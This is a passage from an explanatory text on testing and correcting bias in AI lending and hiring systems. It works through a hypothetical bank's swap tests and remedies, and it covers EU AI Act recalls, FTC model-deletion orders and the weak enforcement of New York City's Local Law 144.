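All three named companies improved a lot and did better than the two unnamed ones, Amazon and Kairos. Neither of those two was tested the first time, so we can't tell how much they had improved without being named. The named companies might also have released better versions without the publicity. Still, Amazon's error rate was close to Megvii's and IBM's original rates, and publicity probably contributed to the difference.

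A later study, *Saving Face* (2020), suggests that the improvement may have been narrow. Amazon's and Microsoft's systems had their smallest gaps between groups when guessing sex, the one task on which both companies had faced a public audit. Both had released updates after the audit results came out. *Saving Face* warns that companies may fix only the tasks that auditors publicise. A bank could likewise remove the surname effect without fixing an unpublicised preference for flawless English.

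### Checking a correction

The bank begins with the simplest correction, an instruction to the model to ignore surnames. (The figures are again invented.) To check whether it works, a tester takes a new list of surnames and 4,000 applications that nobody used while devising the correction. The cases must be new because an engineer who keeps adjusting a system until it passes a particular set of cases may have fixed little else. The tester changes the surname on the original form, before the bank's software processes it, so that the test covers the whole system.

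Suppose that, of n pairs, b end in refusal only with the immigrant surname and c only with the other surname. The gap in refusal rates is then (b − c)/n, and its 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n.

| Correction | Pairs (n) | b | c | Gap in refusals | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to ignore surnames | 4,000 | 490 | 330 | 4.0 points | 2.6 to 5.4 |
| Names removed, small test | 200 | 22 | 18 | 2.0 points | −4.2 to 8.2 |
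| Names removed, full test | 4,000 | 408 | 392 | 0.4 points | −1.0 to 1.8 |

The instruction has barely helped, so the bank strips names from each application before the model reads it and runs a quick test on 200 pairs. The remaining gap is not statistically significant, but the range runs up to 8.2 points, so the original five-point gap could still be there. A better rule than statistical significance is to choose a tolerable gap in advance, say two points, and accept the correction only if the whole range falls below it. The correction meets this rule in the full test. Most of the test's 800 changed decisions come from ordinary randomness in the model's answers, although some could come from names that the software failed to remove, for instance in an email address on a bank statement.

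The tester then checks other groups, since Amsterdam's correction ended with a model that wrongly flagged women more often than men. An address in a district with many immigrants now raises refusals by three points, up from one. Without the name, the model may be using the district to infer what it previously inferred from the name. The result may also be a false alarm, which becomes more likely with each attribute she tests. She should repeat the district test on new cases before the bank changes anything.

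A swap test also doesn't show whether the bank closed the gap by treating one group better or the other worse. Suppose 2,000 of the bank's 10,000 yearly applicants have immigrant surnames. The bank could lower their refusal rate from 43% to 38%, which means 100 fewer refusals, or raise everyone else's from 38% to 43%, which means 400 more. The swap test results would look equally good either way. The bank therefore also has to report its overall refusal rate and, later, whether the people it approved are repaying. It should rerun all the tests whenever the AI company replaces the model.

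### Withdrawing or deleting a model

If no correction passes, the bank can stop using the model. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes how Twitter stopped using its picture-cropping software for most previews, and showed whole images instead, after outside researchers and its own staff confirmed that the software favoured white faces. This was easy for Twitter because users hardly needed the software. A bank still has to decide on loans without its model, and when Amsterdam abandoned its own model, the caseworkers who took over had biases too.

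Under Article 79 of the EU AI Act, a national authority that finds an AI system in breach of the Act can order the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the company fails to act, the authority can restrict or ban the system. Article 93 lets the Commission ask the developer of a general-purpose model to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Most of the duties whose breach would justify an order don't apply to lending systems until December 2027. A recall would also do little about an open-weight model that thousands of people have already copied.

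American regulators have gone further and made companies destroy models, but usually because of how the company got the data. The photo app Everalbum misled customers about face recognition and used their pictures to develop it. In a 2021 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), it agreed to delete the models and algorithms it built with those pictures. In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers agreed to destroy algorithms derived from data its app had collected from children without their parents' permission, and to pay $1.5 million.

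Deletion stops a company from benefiting further from data it had no right to use. Ordering it requires evidence about the source of the data, which a swap test doesn't provide, so a biased model built on lawful data normally wouldn't qualify. The FTC's 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid was closer to the bank's problem. The FTC alleged that the chain's face recognition wrongly marked customers as likely shoplifters, more often in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. The settlement banned Rite Aid from using such systems for five years and required it to delete the images and the algorithms built from them. None of these companies developed large general-purpose models, and deleting such a model would affect every business that rents it.

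### Reopening decisions and paying compensation

Correcting the model helps future applicants, but to help the electrician, the bank has to find out whom the faulty version refused. It needs a log with the date, the application, the model version, the recommendation and the final decision. Suppose the faulty version ran for a year and, according to the log, the bank refused 860 of the 2,000 applicants with immigrant surnames and 3,040, or 38%, of the other 8,000. At that 38% rate, it would have refused 760 applicants in the first group, so the surname effect accounts for about 100 of the 860 refusals.

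The bank cannot tell from the log which 100. If the old version still runs, the bank can submit one person's application many times under different surnames. The model might refuse the electrician 70% of the time under her own surname and 45% of the time under another. The chance that her surname made the difference would then be at least (0.70 − 0.45)/0.70, or 36%. That is a serious possibility, but a bank that reopened only the cases where the surname probably decided the result would leave her out. It might leave out nearly everyone, because when a small bias is spread over many people, the surname is rarely the probable cause of any one refusal.

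American law may encourage this narrow approach. Regulation B keeps the results of some voluntary self-tests confidential if the lender corrects the violations it finds. The lender has to offer relief only to applicants whose rights, according to the test, were more likely than not violated. A lender could argue that the electrician is not among them, though her lawyer could answer that treating her differently was itself the violation.

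Reopening all 3,900 refusals would be simpler and fairer. At half an hour each, that is 1,950 hours, or about a year's work for one loan officer. The bank wouldn't need the old model or have to sort its customers by likely ethnic origin. The officer should see neither the old recommendation nor the old decision. Applicants in the EU can already ask for a human review of an automated credit assessment, but they have to know they have a reason to ask, so the bank should write to them. If it kept its logs only for the AI Act's minimum of six months, it could no longer find half of the refused applicants.

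A new decision doesn't make up for a year without the loan. European data protection law entitles people to compensation for damage that a violation caused, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows an individual to claim her actual losses plus up to $10,000 in punitive damages. The AI Act creates no right to compensation, and the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. Causation is again the obstacle. If the electrician lost a $6,000 contract because she couldn't buy a van, a court may award her nothing for it unless her surname probably caused the refusal. A settlement could instead pay her in proportion to the chance that it did, so a 36% chance would give her $2,160.

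### Penalties, and New York City's hiring law

Under the AI Act, most breaches, including those by developers of general-purpose models, can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. For banned practices, the limits are €35 million and 7%. None of this money goes to the applicants. To impose a fine, an authority has to prove that the company broke a specific duty, for example on data quality or record-keeping, and a biased result is only a starting point for proving this.

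Fines deter companies only if they expect someone to notice a violation. New York City's Local Law 144 has been a test of this. The city has enforced it since July 2023, according to the *AEDT FAQ* from its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). Employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor compare results by sex and race every year, publish the audit and notify applicants. Violations cost $500 to $1,500 a day.

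The audits report impact ratios, which divide each group's selection rate by that of the most successful group. Under a common rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning of discrimination. If a hiring tool had the bank's gap and selected 57% of one group and 62% of another, the ratio would be 0.92, too high to count as a warning. The law itself sets no minimum and doesn't require employers to fix anything. It also leaves auditors to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out.

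In late 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for these audits and notices, spending up to half an hour on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, reports that 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 a notice, including only 11 that had posted both.

The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. It applies only if a tool's output is the only factor, outweighs every other factor, or overrules other conclusions, including human ones. Each employer judges that for itself, so two employers using the same software could reach different answers. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Wright's team coined the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no audit and can't tell whether its absence is legal.

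The published audits looked suspiciously good. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold. Some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. A lawyer might well advise this, because an employer could owe at most $547,500 for not publishing for a year, counting one violation a day, while a published audit with a bad ratio could help a plaintiff win much more. Before the search began, one employer in the study had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8. The researchers couldn't establish why.

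The city did little to find the silent employers. *Null Compliance* notes that enforcement relied on complaints, which applicants are unlikely to make about a tool they don't know exists. The State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. At 32 companies, the Comptroller's auditors found 17 possible violations where the city had found one, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports. Their report called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the city's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

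These 17 were possible violations, and 32 companies are too few to estimate a citywide rate. But according to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had most trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, the same problem the students had two years earlier. The city could remove much of this problem by making every large employer file a short statement of whether it uses such a tool and why it is exempt if it claims to be, because anyone could then see that a missing statement was a violation.
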